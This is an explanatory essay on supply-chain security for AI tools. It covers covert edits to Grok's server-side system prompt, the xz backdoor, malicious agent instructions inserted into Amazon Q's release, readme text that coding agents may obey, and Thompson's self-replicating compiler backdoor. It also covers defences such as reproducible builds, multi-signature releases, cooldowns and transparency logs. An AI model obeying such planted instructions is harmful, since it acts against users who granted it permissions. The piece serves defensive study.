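Freund could investigate the xz backdoor because he had a copy of it. He could examine the library on his computer and compare the archive with the repository. Users have no copy of a server-side prompt to examine, and when the prompt changes, the app on their phone or computer keeps the same version number and digest.

Most of the precautions users can take against an altered artifact also don't work against an altered prompt. Switching off automatic updates doesn't preserve the old prompt, and delaying new releases has no effect because there is no release. New instructions take effect with the next question. The company can remove them just as quickly, which limited the damage in February, but an insider could also make a change for an hour and then restore the original text.

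AI coding assistants have this weakness too if their makers supply part of the prompt from a server. Somebody at the company could leave the extension as reviewers approved it and still give its agent new instructions to carry out with the permissions the user has already granted. The attacker who targeted Amazon Q had to put the harmful instructions into a release, so outside researchers could later download and read them. If the instructions had been on a server, researchers would have needed Amazon to show them a copy.

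Users can still notice strange behaviour. The May change was obvious because Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations. The February change made Grok leave sources out, which is much harder to see in any single answer. People found it because xAI let users read the prompt.

### What became of xAI's promises

xAI did begin to publish its prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a non-profit organisation's assessment of AI companies, listed a public GitHub repository with the prompts for several Grok products. It found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

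The repository was only a copy, however, and could be incomplete. In July 2025 xAI apologised after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, and quoted some of the instructions it blamed. The programmer Simon Willison looked for one of these instructions in the history of the published prompts and couldn't find it. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and should automate the process. As with xz, the public repository lacked something that was in the product, but Grok's users had no copy of the running prompt to compare with the published one.

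Later that month, xAI did post a change to its Grok 4 prompt on GitHub, according to Willison (2025). Users also objected to changes that xAI apparently intended. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. People can read a published prompt and argue about what it says, but they can't tell from the text whether anybody approved it.

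The practice then seems to have lapsed. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing on a site that tracks GitHub projects, dated the repository's last change to six months earlier. xAI might have left the prompts unchanged in that time, but this seems unlikely given how often it had changed them before. In April, Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

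It is unclear whether xAI kept the other two promises. VentureBeat wrote as if the monitoring team were already on call, but the company had said only that it was setting one up. The antisemitic posts two months later don't show whether the team existed, because it would respond to bad answers after they had appeared. Outsiders also can't tell from the published prompts whether the company's systems now block unreviewed changes.

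### Telling an insider from a thief

A system that checks only credentials and permissions can't distinguish an insider from an outsider who has stolen the insider's credentials, because the signature, upload or prompt change is valid in both cases.

The way a release is published sometimes reveals that an attacker is using stolen access. Cline's unauthorised release looked suspicious because it arrived by a different route from the project's other recent releases. A system can also flag an unfamiliar computer or network. Such checks would not have flagged Jia Tan, who had published xz releases in the usual way for 11 months. An attacker with stolen access can also use the usual route, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026.

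Freund and Persson both considered whether somebody had taken over an honest developer's accounts. Persson noted that the attacker had either prepared for a long time or obtained the developer's signing key, GitHub account and probably everything else. Freund thought a break-in less likely, because the same person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks. An intruder would have had to hold those conversations without the real developer noticing. This is good evidence, but it came from people reading emails, and no automatic check of the release would have found it.

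The time zones of Jia Tan's commits, which people searched for clues, are weak evidence because a commit's author and time come from the committer's own computer. Collin's review notes, on the Tukaani project's website, give ordinary explanations for the odd time zones, such as one developer committing work in another's name with permission. GitHub's records of who logged in, and from where, would be better evidence because the suspect can't write them. Even GitHub seems to have been unsure at first, since it suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's a few days later.

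A company knows who its staff are, so xAI could ask the owner of the account that changed the prompt in May and compare the answer with its login records. Its public statement did not name anyone or rule out a stolen account, although its promise to restrict employees suggests that it blamed an employee. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee". Those replies are not evidence, because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt, and Grok may have been repeating what people were saying on X.

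The distinction between theft and insider tampering matters most when choosing a fix. After a theft, a project can revoke the stolen credential and make another theft harder by using a login device that never leaves the office. These measures don't stop an insider, who has the device and would receive the replacement credential. To stop an insider, a project has to require someone else's approval, and *Federated Trust* suggests that xz could have required signatures from two of three independent parties.

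Checking past work is also harder after an insider attack. Cline traced every commit to a team member or a reviewed contribution. That is a sensible way to look for an intruder, but all of Jia Tan's commits would have passed, so Collin had to judge the content of the changes. Only eight commits introduced the malicious files, but to be sure of that, Collin reviewed the project's history from December 2022 onwards and finished two months after Freund's report.

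On the day of the report, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned other developers not to trust even the older archives on the project's website, because the attacker had a signing key and could have altered them. But only Collin had access to the main website, and the two maintainers signed with different keys, so users could check who had signed an older archive. Collin confirmed having personally created every archive that carried Collin's signature.

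## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

TanStack's malicious releases had valid provenance attestations, so checking the attestations did not expose them. Another way to check a release is to rebuild it elsewhere and compare the packages. TanStack's attackers had put their files in the project's cache, not in its source code, so building the same commit on a clean machine would have produced a different package.

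Independent rebuilding works as a check only if two honest builds produce the same file. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit. The build environment includes the version of every tool and package that the build uses. The artifact can't depend on anything else, such as the time of day or the name of the developer's home folder.

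A rebuilder is a person or organisation that builds someone else's release again to check it. Rebuilders need no secrets from the publisher and don't have to trust its build pipeline. Google, which runs a rebuilding service, argues that rebuilding means a package's security no longer has to depend on that pipeline.

### Why two honest builds differ

Timestamps cause the most trouble for reproducible builds, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. Many build tools write the current date into the program, and an archive usually records when each file last changed. An archive may also list its files in whatever order the disk returned them, and record the builder's user name and file permissions. Some tools write the full path of the build folder into the finished program. Others give different results under different language settings, or when several parts of the build run at once.

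These differences rarely affect how the program behaves. Unpinned dependencies are more serious, because two builds on different days can then contain different code.

Suppose two developers build version 2.4.0 of the imaginary AI extension from the same commit, on different days and different computers. Each build produces a .vsix file, a zip archive that here holds only a description, a readme and one program. The two files' digests don't match, so the developers run diffoscope, which unpacks both archives and shows the differences.

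| Difference | First build | Second build | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File dates | Monday, 10:02 | Tuesday, 15:40 | Use the time of the commit in both |
| File order | Program, readme, description | Readme, description, program | Sort the files by name |
| Path inside the program | /home/maria/assistant | /home/tom/work/assistant | Record paths relative to the project folder |
| Helper package | Version 1.3.0 | Version 1.3.1, released that morning | Install the exact version in the lock file |

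For the dates, both developers set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a standard setting that holds a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Build tools that support it use that time instead of the current one. *Allow for reproducible .vsix packages* (stevedlawrence, 2024), a code change from December 2024, added this support to Microsoft's packaging tool for extensions and made the tool sort files before packing them. Its test packs the same files twice, with different dates and in opposite orders, and checks that the two packages are identical.

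The digests match only if the developers make all four repairs and use the same language settings and default file permissions. The packaging tool sorts names by the computer's language rules and still records permissions, and Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* warns that both can vary between machines.

### How much several rebuilders add

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of secretly controlling any given rebuilder, independently of the others. Three rebuilders can agree on a false result only if the attacker controls all three, which has a probability of (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance of false agreement is at most that, because the attacker must also make all three report the same altered file.

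If users accept a release when any two of the three agree, the limit rises to 0.00725, or about 1 in 138. Requiring all three to agree is safer but easier to disrupt, because a single wrong digest can hold up a genuine release. The attacker has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of controlling at least one of the three.

The calculation depends on the rebuilders being independent, but they often share something. Suppose all three download the same compression library during the build, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has poisoned it. The probability of a false agreement is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101, which is 1 in 99 instead of 1 in 8,000. Adding more rebuilders can't bring it below 1 in 100.

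A lock file that records the poisoned version doesn't help, because every rebuilder will then install it.

Shared inputs are common in practice. Debian's rebuilders missed the xz backdoor because they started from the tampered release archive. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt hundreds of thousands of packages from nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix package manager, but always fetched the tools and source code from the Nix project's own cache. This suited their purpose, because old source code often disappears from its original site. But rebuilders who worked this way would not notice a tool that was already malicious in the cache when the first build used it.

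Users benefit only if rebuilders publish signed results and installers check them. Malka and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, the infrastructure for this did not exist yet.

### What researchers have measured

Some studies test whether a build gives the same result twice under slightly different conditions, while others test whether an outsider can reproduce the file that users download, which is much harder. More than 95% of Debian packages pass the first kind of test. But Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, cite a comparison with the packages on Debian's download server in which about 30% matched.

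A 2025 study took 4,000 random packages from each of several registries and built each package repeatedly on one machine, changing conditions such as the time, language setting, file order and default permissions. All the npm and Rust packages came out identical each time, compared with 12.2% for PyPI, 2.1% for Maven (the main Java registry) and none for RubyGems (the Ruby registry).

Most of the failures had simple causes. npm's and Rust's packaging tools wrote fixed values into the archive, while the others recorded the actual time by default. Setting a fixed time raised the share of reproducible packages to 92.6% for Maven and 97.1% for RubyGems. With small changes to the packaging tools, PyPI reached 98% and RubyGems 99.9%. Maintainers of a registry's packaging tools can therefore fix thousands of packages without involving each author.

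npm's 100% doesn't mean that outsiders can reproduce what npm serves. Solarin and colleagues, in their later study of 34,005 packages, tried to do that using only public information. For packages without attestations, they managed to finish a rebuild for 50.9% on npm and 49.1% on PyPI. Of the finished rebuilds, 52.9% on npm and 64.6% on PyPI matched the published file, even after the researchers set aside differences they considered harmless. Overall, they could confirm roughly a quarter of the npm packages and a third of the PyPI ones. They had already left out packages that listed no public repository.

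When the researchers built a package twice, the two results were identical at least 93% of the time on every registry. It was harder to find out how the publisher had built the package. The researchers looked closely at 134 packages that didn't exactly match the published version, and the most common cause was a different version of a build tool or dependency. In other cases, the publisher's workflow had edited the source code or generated extra files before packing.

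Packages with attestations were much easier to reproduce, but the attestations themselves helped little. For those same packages, using the attestation to find the commit instead of guessing it improved results by at most 3.6 percentage points. It seems that projects that publish attestations also tend to have tidier builds.

An attestation can name the wrong commit for a rebuild. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a release of freezegun, a Python testing library. The release workflow started from one commit and then made another that changed the version number to 1.5.2. The attestation named the first commit, so a rebuild from that commit produced version 1.5.1.

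Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 PyPI releases from popular packages, excluding any that contained compiled code, with two automatic tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of the releases and OSS Rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's packages and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published file, so each tool exactly reproduced about a tenth of the releases.

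LiteLLM was among the failures. OSS Rebuild could not handle the build tool used for version 1.83.13, which came out after the March 2026 attack. Macaron failed on a later test version because it couldn't get the exact build tool LiteLLM required.

Google announced OSS Rebuild in July 2025. The service works out a likely build recipe from a package's published information, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the published version after removing differences such as timestamps. If they match, it publishes its own attestation. It covers npm, PyPI and the Rust registry, but according to the project, it rebuilds only the most popular packages.

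Solarin and colleagues compared Google's OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 packages. Their tool confirmed 55% of them, and OSS Rebuild confirmed 26%. But OSS Rebuild did not yet cover half of the sample, and the researchers knew their own tool better. On the npm packages that OSS Rebuild did cover, it confirmed 46% and their tool confirmed 39%.

The best results come from projects that control the whole build. Nix runs each build in isolation from a recipe that lists every input. Malka and colleagues ran 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of nixpkgs taken between 2017 and 2023 and compared the results with the files the project distributed at the time. More than 99% of the packages still built, even the oldest. Between 69% and 91% were identical to the original, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020.

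That drop came from an update to pip that changed how the tool prepared Python files. The share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points to 6%, then recovered after a fix. Most repairs in nixpkgs seem to have been accidental. The researchers found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of 100 sampled changes that made a package reproducible.

The extended study, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), covers 1,321,000 builds from 2015 to 2024. The share of reproducible packages rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. Nix already used isolated builds and complete recipes at the start, so these alone can't explain the rise. Years of small corrections to compilers and packaging tools probably contributed a great deal.

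The npm results are probably the closest guide to editor extensions, since these consist mostly of JavaScript. The results are somewhat encouraging, because npm packages whose code a tool had combined and compressed, as it does for many extensions, matched more often than packages of plain source files. Compiled components made matches much rarer, and an AI extension that comes as a separate file for each type of computer, as Claude Code does, may well contain such components.

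### Which differences to ignore

A registry that raised an alarm for every non-identical rebuild would do so for most packages on PyPI. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who see mostly false alarms stop reading them. Their program, daleq4py, converts each package into a list of facts, removes those that can't affect behaviour and compares the rest. It accepted as equivalent 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's packages whose source code matched the published source, and 60.2% of Macaron's.

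An attacker could try to hide a change among the differences that such a program ignores. The unauthorised Cline release differed from the genuine one only in the file that describes the package, where the attacker had added an installation script. A comparison that skipped that file would have missed the change. Solarin and colleagues ignored only certain fields in that file, none of which can run anything, but they still caution that a match doesn't prove the ignored differences harmless.

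Solarin and colleagues' least strict level allows differences in documentation. This is reasonable for an ordinary library because a computer doesn't run a readme, but a coding agent may read that file and follow instructions in it. For AI tools, it would be safer to treat any change in wording as a change in the program. Daleq4py does this for most text files, ignoring only differences in line endings.

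### Harmful source code and compromised compilers

A rebuilder who starts from malicious source code gets the same malicious program as the publisher. The changed packaging script in Amazon Q Developer was in the official repository, so anyone who used it to rebuild version 1.84.0 would have included the attacker's instructions too. The matching digests would have confirmed only that Amazon's build service had correctly built the release from the code and scripts in the repository.

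In a harder version of this problem, the source code is clean but every rebuild is still malicious. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described it in a 1984 lecture. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and most compilers are themselves compiled by an earlier copy.

Thompson imagined changing a compiler so that it recognised the login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete both changes from the source. The compiled program still contains them and adds them to every new copy of the compiler it builds. Rebuilders who use that compiler will all produce the same backdoored login program.

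Using a different compiler avoids the hidden code, but it also produces different bytes, so the rebuilders can no longer compare digests. Diverse double-compiling, a method that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed, gets around this by compiling twice. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, which should behave like the suspect one even though its bytes are different.
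2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way have processed the same source. If it contains Thompson's hidden code, the result of step 2 won't contain that code and the files will differ. The second compiler may have other faults, but it must not contain the same hidden code. The method also needs reproducible builds, since otherwise a stray timestamp would cause a mismatch. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read that source.

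According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the Go programming language's compiler and related tools have come out identical on every operating system since 2023, and the programmer Andrew Ayer has independently confirmed more than 2,600 builds of them without a mismatch. This is strong evidence that nobody altered the published files after the build. But if all these builds started from the same earlier Go compiler, hidden code in that compiler could have survived in every copy.

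Other build tools pose a similar risk to the compiler. An extension's bundler, which combines and compresses its code, could add something malicious to every extension it processes. Dietrich and White's program reduces this risk for Python packages because it can accept two packages as a match even when they were built with different versions of a trusted build tool. A rebuilder can then deliberately use a different version from the publisher's, and anything malicious that the publisher's copy added should appear as a difference.

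### Closed-source tools

Outsiders can't rebuild a program such as Cursor's editor, because the company doesn't publish its source code. The company can still use the method by running two or more build systems of its own. Each one fetches the approved commit, builds the program and sends the digest to the signing system, which signs the release only if the digests agree. The comparison has to come before signing, because adding a signature to a file changes its digest.

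Independent rebuilding could have stopped the SolarWinds attack. A second build platform without the attacker's implant would have produced a clean copy of Orion. Its digest would have differed from the backdoored copy's, and SolarWinds would not have signed the backdoored copy. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit behind many open-source projects, lets its projects build and sign releases on automated systems only if the builds are reproducible.

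The two builders need separate administrators, credentials and caches. In the second attack on LiteLLM, seven months after the one in March 2026, a single stolen token gave the attacker full control of every repository, so a second builder under the same account would have been compromised too. The builders should also avoid taking packages from a single internal mirror, or at least check them against digests from another source. The signing system also becomes an obvious target, since an attacker who controls it can skip the comparison.

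Users can't check any of this, so they have to take the company's word for it. The company could give an outside auditor access to the source code under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor run one of the builders. Users would then only have to trust that at least one of them is honest and uncompromised, which is easier than trusting the company alone.

### Model weights

Some AI tools include a model, whose weights are the numbers that training produces. Rebuilding the weights requires repeating the training. This is extremely expensive for a large model, and even without tampering, the result would rarely be an identical file.

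Training a model twice can produce different results, partly because computers round their calculations. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training spreads many additions over many processors, and their order can vary from run to run. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences grow. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually makes training slower, but to reproduce a model exactly they would also need the same hardware, software and data.

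If retraining a model produces weights with a different digest, that is almost no evidence that somebody tampered with the original training. Developers can use digests to confirm that they have the weights the company released, and they can often rebuild later steps, such as converting the weights to another file format. But they can't use a rebuild to confirm that the weights came from the data and instructions the company describes.

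## Second approvals, release delays and public logs

Independent rebuilding can't expose malicious instructions that are already in the source code, as they were in Amazon Q Developer. Other controls don't depend on the build. A project can require a second person to approve every change, users can wait before installing a new version, and publishers can list their releases in a public log where an unexpected release would stand out.

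### A second person for every change

SLSA has a scale for source code as well as one for builds. At the highest source level, Source L4, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer or, if the change comes from an outsider, two reviewers. According to SLSA's *Source*, approval covers only the final revision, so an author who edits the code after a review needs another review. Approval for one branch also doesn't apply to another.

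Under this rule, the person who stole Amazon's token would have needed at least one AWS employee to approve the altered packaging script. But SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that proposes updates to dependencies. If the stolen token had belonged to an exempt robot, the commit would have gone through without that approval.

Only humans count as trusted people in SLSA. If a developer has an AI agent write a change and then approves it, that is one of the two required approvals, and a colleague must still give the other.

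An administrator may be able to switch the rule off, as the attacker did at LiteLLM in October 2026 with the owner's token. SLSA deals with this by having the source control system issue signed statements listing the rules it enforced for each revision. If a rule lapses, the project can't claim continuous enforcement across the gap. Users could refuse revisions from that period, but only if their tools check these statements.

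Even when a change needs a second approval, two dishonest people can approve each other's changes, and one person may control both accounts. The xz attacker seems to have used several false names. If Hans Jansen had become a maintainer alongside Jia Tan, every malicious commit could have had two approvals. Inattention is probably more common than collusion. For example, xAI's reviewers reportedly missed the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt.

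A project with one maintainer can't meet a rule that requires a second person's approval. Lasse Collin was in that position with xz, and the rule would have given him one more reason to accept Jia Tan's help. Reviewing the repository would also have missed the part of the backdoor that was only in the release archives.

### Two of three signatures

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of research published in 2010, can require several people to sign a release. Its signatures cover a list of files with their sizes and digests. Installers accept a new list only if the number of valid signatures from different keys meets a set threshold.

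Suppose Maria, Tom and Ines each hold a key for the imaginary AI extension, and the threshold is two, so two of them must sign each list of digests. The list for version 2.4.0 gives the digest of "hello", which begins 2cf24dba. An attacker who wants users to install "hello!" instead needs a new list with its digest, which begins ce06092f.

| What happens | Keys that count | What the installer does |
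|---|---|---|
| Maria and Tom sign the genuine list | 2 | Accepts it |
| A thief signs the false list with Maria's key | 1 | Rejects it |
| The thief signs it again with the same key | 1 | Rejects it |
| Maria loses her key, and Tom and Ines sign the genuine list | 2 | Accepts it |
| The thief steals Tom's key too and signs with both | 2 | Accepts the false list |

The project also needs a way to replace Maria's key. TUF keeps the permitted keys and the threshold in a separate file called the root, and the installer comes with a first copy. A new root needs enough signatures from the old root's keys and enough from its own. Holders usually keep these keys offline because they rarely need them.

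TUF also helps against an attacker who serves an old, genuine release with a known security flaw, which an ordinary signature check would accept. Each list has a version number and an expiry date. An installer rejects a list with a lower number than one it has already seen. It also rejects expired lists, so an attacker can't keep serving the same old list indefinitely.

The threshold sets only how many keys must sign, so it gives little protection if one break-in exposes several of them. In the October attack on LiteLLM, a single leaked master key led the attacker to tokens belonging to two engineers, enough to start and approve the release. The second signature also gives much less protection if Tom signs whatever digest Maria sends him. Tom could build the extension independently and sign only if the digests match, which would protect users from Maria as well as from somebody who had stolen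 her key.

### Approving the finished package

In May 2026, npm made an approval step generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a pipeline can upload a finished package to a queue, where users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A project can limit its trusted publishing to this queue, so its workflow can't release anything directly.

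With that limit in place, the malicious code in TanStack's workflow could only have added packages to the queue. The maintainers would have found dozens of unplanned versions from a failed workflow run, but only if they checked the queue. According to npm's *staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with one login check, if each is from a different package. TanStack's attackers published two versions of each of 42 packages, so a careless maintainer could have released one version of each in a single step.

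npm doesn't require the approver to be a second person. Anyone with permission to publish the package can approve it, which means that a project with one maintainer can use the queue. It protects that project against a stolen token but does nothing about a dishonest maintainer.

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that from around January 2027, publishing tokens that skip the second login factor will still be able to add a package to the approval queue but not publish it directly. Cline's nightly job had to publish without anyone present, so the token stolen from it probably skipped the second factor. Under the new rule, a thief with that token would also need a maintainer to approve the release.

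Projects that publish to PyPI from GitHub can require a person to approve the publishing job, and GitHub can stop whoever started the job from approving it. The reviewer usually decides before the job runs, so if the same job also builds the package, there is no finished file to inspect yet. PEP 694, a proposal first written in 2022, would add a staging step to PyPI that lets maintainers examine an upload before it becomes public.

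### Current release delays

A release delay, or cooldown, keeps an installer from choosing a version until it has been public for a set time. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) traces its spread among JavaScript tools, from pnpm and Yarn in September 2025 to npm in February 2026. The Python installers pip, uv and Poetry now offer one, as does Ruby's Bundler. Rust's package manager has it only in test versions, and a proposal for Go was still under discussion.

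The defaults vary widely. The table includes Dependabot, Renovate and Snyk because they propose updates to a project's dependencies, often before a developer has heard of the new version.

| Tool | Delay unless somebody changes it |
|---|---|
| VS Code, automatic extension updates | 12 hours (two hours when introduced in June 2026) |
| Cursor, extensions | None |
| pnpm | One day |
| Dependabot | Three days |
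| Renovate, npm packages | Three days, in its recommended settings |
| Snyk, automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days, with no way to change it |

pnpm's default one-day delay dates from version 11.0, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. npm measures the delay in days and pnpm in minutes, so a user who copies a setting of 7 from npm to pnpm gets a delay of seven minutes. Older versions of a tool may also ignore a setting they don't recognise, while npm 12 and pnpm 12 report an error.

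VS Code's delay doesn't apply to a first installation. InfoQ (2026) also called the original exemption for trusted publishers strange, because these publishers have so many users. An attacker who took over one of their accounts would have reached all those users without any delay.

### How long malicious versions stay available

The best-known figure comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten supply-chain attacks. According to *package managers need to cool down*, the attacker in eight of them had less than a week before the malicious release was discovered or removed. AWS says a one-day delay would have blocked every attack on a list it compiled, including several in which the malicious release had valid provenance.

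Neither list can include attacks that nobody has discovered, so both probably overstate how well delays work. The cases in the earlier sections vary more widely. LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for about two and a half hours in March 2026 and about an hour and three quarters in October, and Cline's was the latest version for about eight hours. A one-day delay would have been long enough for all three, but not for AWS's altered Amazon Q release, which was the latest version for about 31 hours. Even a week would have been too short for the xz backdoor.

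### Would 12 hours have stopped the altered Claude Code extension?

The altered copies of Claude Code were on Cursor's marketplace for just over 11 hours in October 2026. The attacker had changed the contents of existing versions, and according to Cursor's *Extensions*, the release delay runs from when a version was published. Heaton argues that any delay above about 12 hours would have kept every machine from installing the altered copies, "because they were gone by then", but that would be right only if the attacker had published a new version.

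If version 2.1.313 had come out at 8 p.m. Pacific time on 28 October, a 12-hour delay would have ended at 8 a.m. the next day, and Cursor would have served the altered copy for five and a half hours, until the altered copies were removed at 1:35 p.m. A 12-hour delay would have protected everyone only if the version had been published after 1:35 a.m. on 29 October. The 24-hour delay Heaton recommended would have worked for anything published after 1:35 p.m. on 28 October.

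The attacker had also altered the older version 2.1.312. If an editor responds to a delay by installing the newest version that is old enough, it could have skipped the altered 2.1.313 but installed the altered 2.1.312. Users who already had the genuine 2.1.312 would have been safe, since their editor had no reason to download it again.

Heaton's claim can't be settled without the publication times. A delay might have protected many users, but the length of the attack alone doesn't show that it would have protected all of them.

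A better delay for this kind of attack would start when a file's digest first appeared. The altered files had new digests, so the delay would have restarted at about 2:27 a.m., and 12 hours would have been enough. The editor would need a record of those first appearances that an attacker with access to the cache couldn't change. Cursor also offers enterprise teams a setting that requires valid Open VSX signatures before installation. If it worked as described, it would have rejected the altered files however old they were.

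For components of GitHub build workflows, Dependabot measures the release delay from the date of the commit behind a version tag, so a commit made 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day delay. An attacker can also set the commit date to anything.

### If everyone waits

If everyone waited a week to install new releases, malware might go unnoticed until then, because early users are sometimes the ones who find it. An engineer discovered LiteLLM's malicious version in March because it crashed a laptop minutes after the upload, and Andres Freund found the xz backdoor while using Debian's development version. With fewer early users, both discoveries might have taken longer.

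But security companies also examine new releases without waiting for someone to be harmed. StepSecurity flagged Cline's unauthorised release 14 minutes after the upload because of how it had been published. Some people will also always install early, either to test new versions or because they have never changed a setting. Users who wait benefit from both the companies' checks and these early installations, so a delay is most useful where somebody is examining new releases.

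Attackers can adapt to release delays. A release that downloads its harmful part later, or does nothing until a certain date, may look clean for the whole delay. A delay also does little about counterfeit extensions that stay harmless for months, although it would apply again to the update that added the malware.

Delays do more immediate harm when the new version fixes a security flaw. Publishing the fix often shows attackers where the flaw is, and a user with a seven-day delay stays vulnerable for another week. Dependabot therefore skips its delay for security updates and sets pnpm and Yarn to skip theirs. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the version in use has a published security warning. Rust's developers chose instead to have users name the exact new version they want, which avoids a permanent list of exempt packages.

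These exceptions depend on somebody publishing a warning. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in an ordinary release without announcing it, the installer will delay the fix like any other release. A one-day delay seems a reasonable compromise for most users, since it is long enough to avoid many of the known attacks and holds up urgent fixes for much less time than a week-long delay. A longer delay is less risky for a company that can review security fixes by hand.

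### How a public log works

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them. Suppose a log contains four releases with the digests A, B, C and D. The operator hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D to get CD. The operator then hashes AB and CD together to get one digest for the entire log, and signs and publishes that digest.

To show that C is in the log, the operator sends D and AB to the user's editor. The editor combines C with D to get CD, then combines AB with CD. If the result equals the published digest, C is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows. For a million releases, it needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The operator can use a similar proof to show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

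A log is particularly useful against an attacker who sends a malicious release to only a few chosen people. Suppose an attacker has stolen the extension makers' signing key and sends one journalist an altered version 2.4.0. Other users get the genuine file, so they see nothing wrong. But if the journalist's code editor requires an inclusion proof, the attacker must put the altered file's digest in the public log. Anyone who checks the log can then see two digests for version 2.4.0.

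A dishonest log operator could show the journalist a different log from the one other people see. The two logs would have different overall digests, but someone would have to compare them to notice. Some systems use independent witnesses, who sign a log's digest after checking that the log extends the version they last saw. The editor can then refuse any log without enough witness signatures.

Go has used a public log for its packages since 2019. The first time somebody requests a version through the usual service, the log records that version's digest, and Go's tools by default reject a public package whose digest doesn't match. A similar log for editor extensions, with entries from Open VSX, could have exposed the altered copies in Cursor's cache if Cursor's editor had checked it.

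A log can also preserve a malicious release, as happened in Go's system. In 2025, Socket reported on a counterfeit of the BoltDB database package. The attacker got Go's download service to store a malicious version, then moved the tag in the source repository to clean code. People who read the repository saw the clean code, while Go's tools kept installing the malicious version with its correct, unchanged digest.

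### Somebody has to read the log

Public logs provide warnings only if someone has set up alerts. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that a certificate authority had been issuing unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 since February 2024, 12 in all. Websites use these certificates to prove their identity to browsers. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare ran a service for monitoring such logs, but it had failed to set up suitable alerts for that address.

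Software publishers could miss signs of tampering in public logs. Sigstore's log recorded attestations for TanStack's 84 malicious releases, but the project had no alert system of its own. A program that compared new log entries with a list of planned releases could have warned the maintainers as soon as the first entries appeared.

The publisher is best placed to spot an unexpected release in a public log because outsiders rarely know which releases it intended. Outsiders can still spot two files with the same version number, or ask the publisher about an entry they can't match to a download. A log that contains only digests doesn't show what an unexpected release does, so investigators also need a copy of the file.

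### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a transparency log for AI software that users never install. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. These requests may contain personal messages or documents, and Apple wanted outsiders to be able to check what software processes them.

When one of Apple's servers starts, its security hardware produces a signed measurement that identifies the software running on the server. The user's device checks the measurement against a public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If somebody at Apple secretly installed altered software on a server, users' devices should block requests to that server. If that person added the altered software to the log, researchers could see the new entry.

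Grok's users had no comparable check when somebody changed its prompt. A company that copied Apple's design could give its users one, but only if it included the prompt in the measured software. If the server loaded the prompt separately after starting, somebody could change the prompt without changing the measurement.

Apple's system is also meant to prevent an attacker from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. An attacker would therefore have to compromise much more of the system to be confident of reaching a particular person.

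In October 2024, Apple released tools that let researchers inspect the server software and run it on a Mac, and it published the source code of some components. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple promised to publish the software for each production release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related updates were already available. Researchers might therefore see a suspicious entry weeks before they could examine the software behind it.

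In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini would form the basis of Apple's next AI models. They said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on users' devices and Private Cloud Compute.
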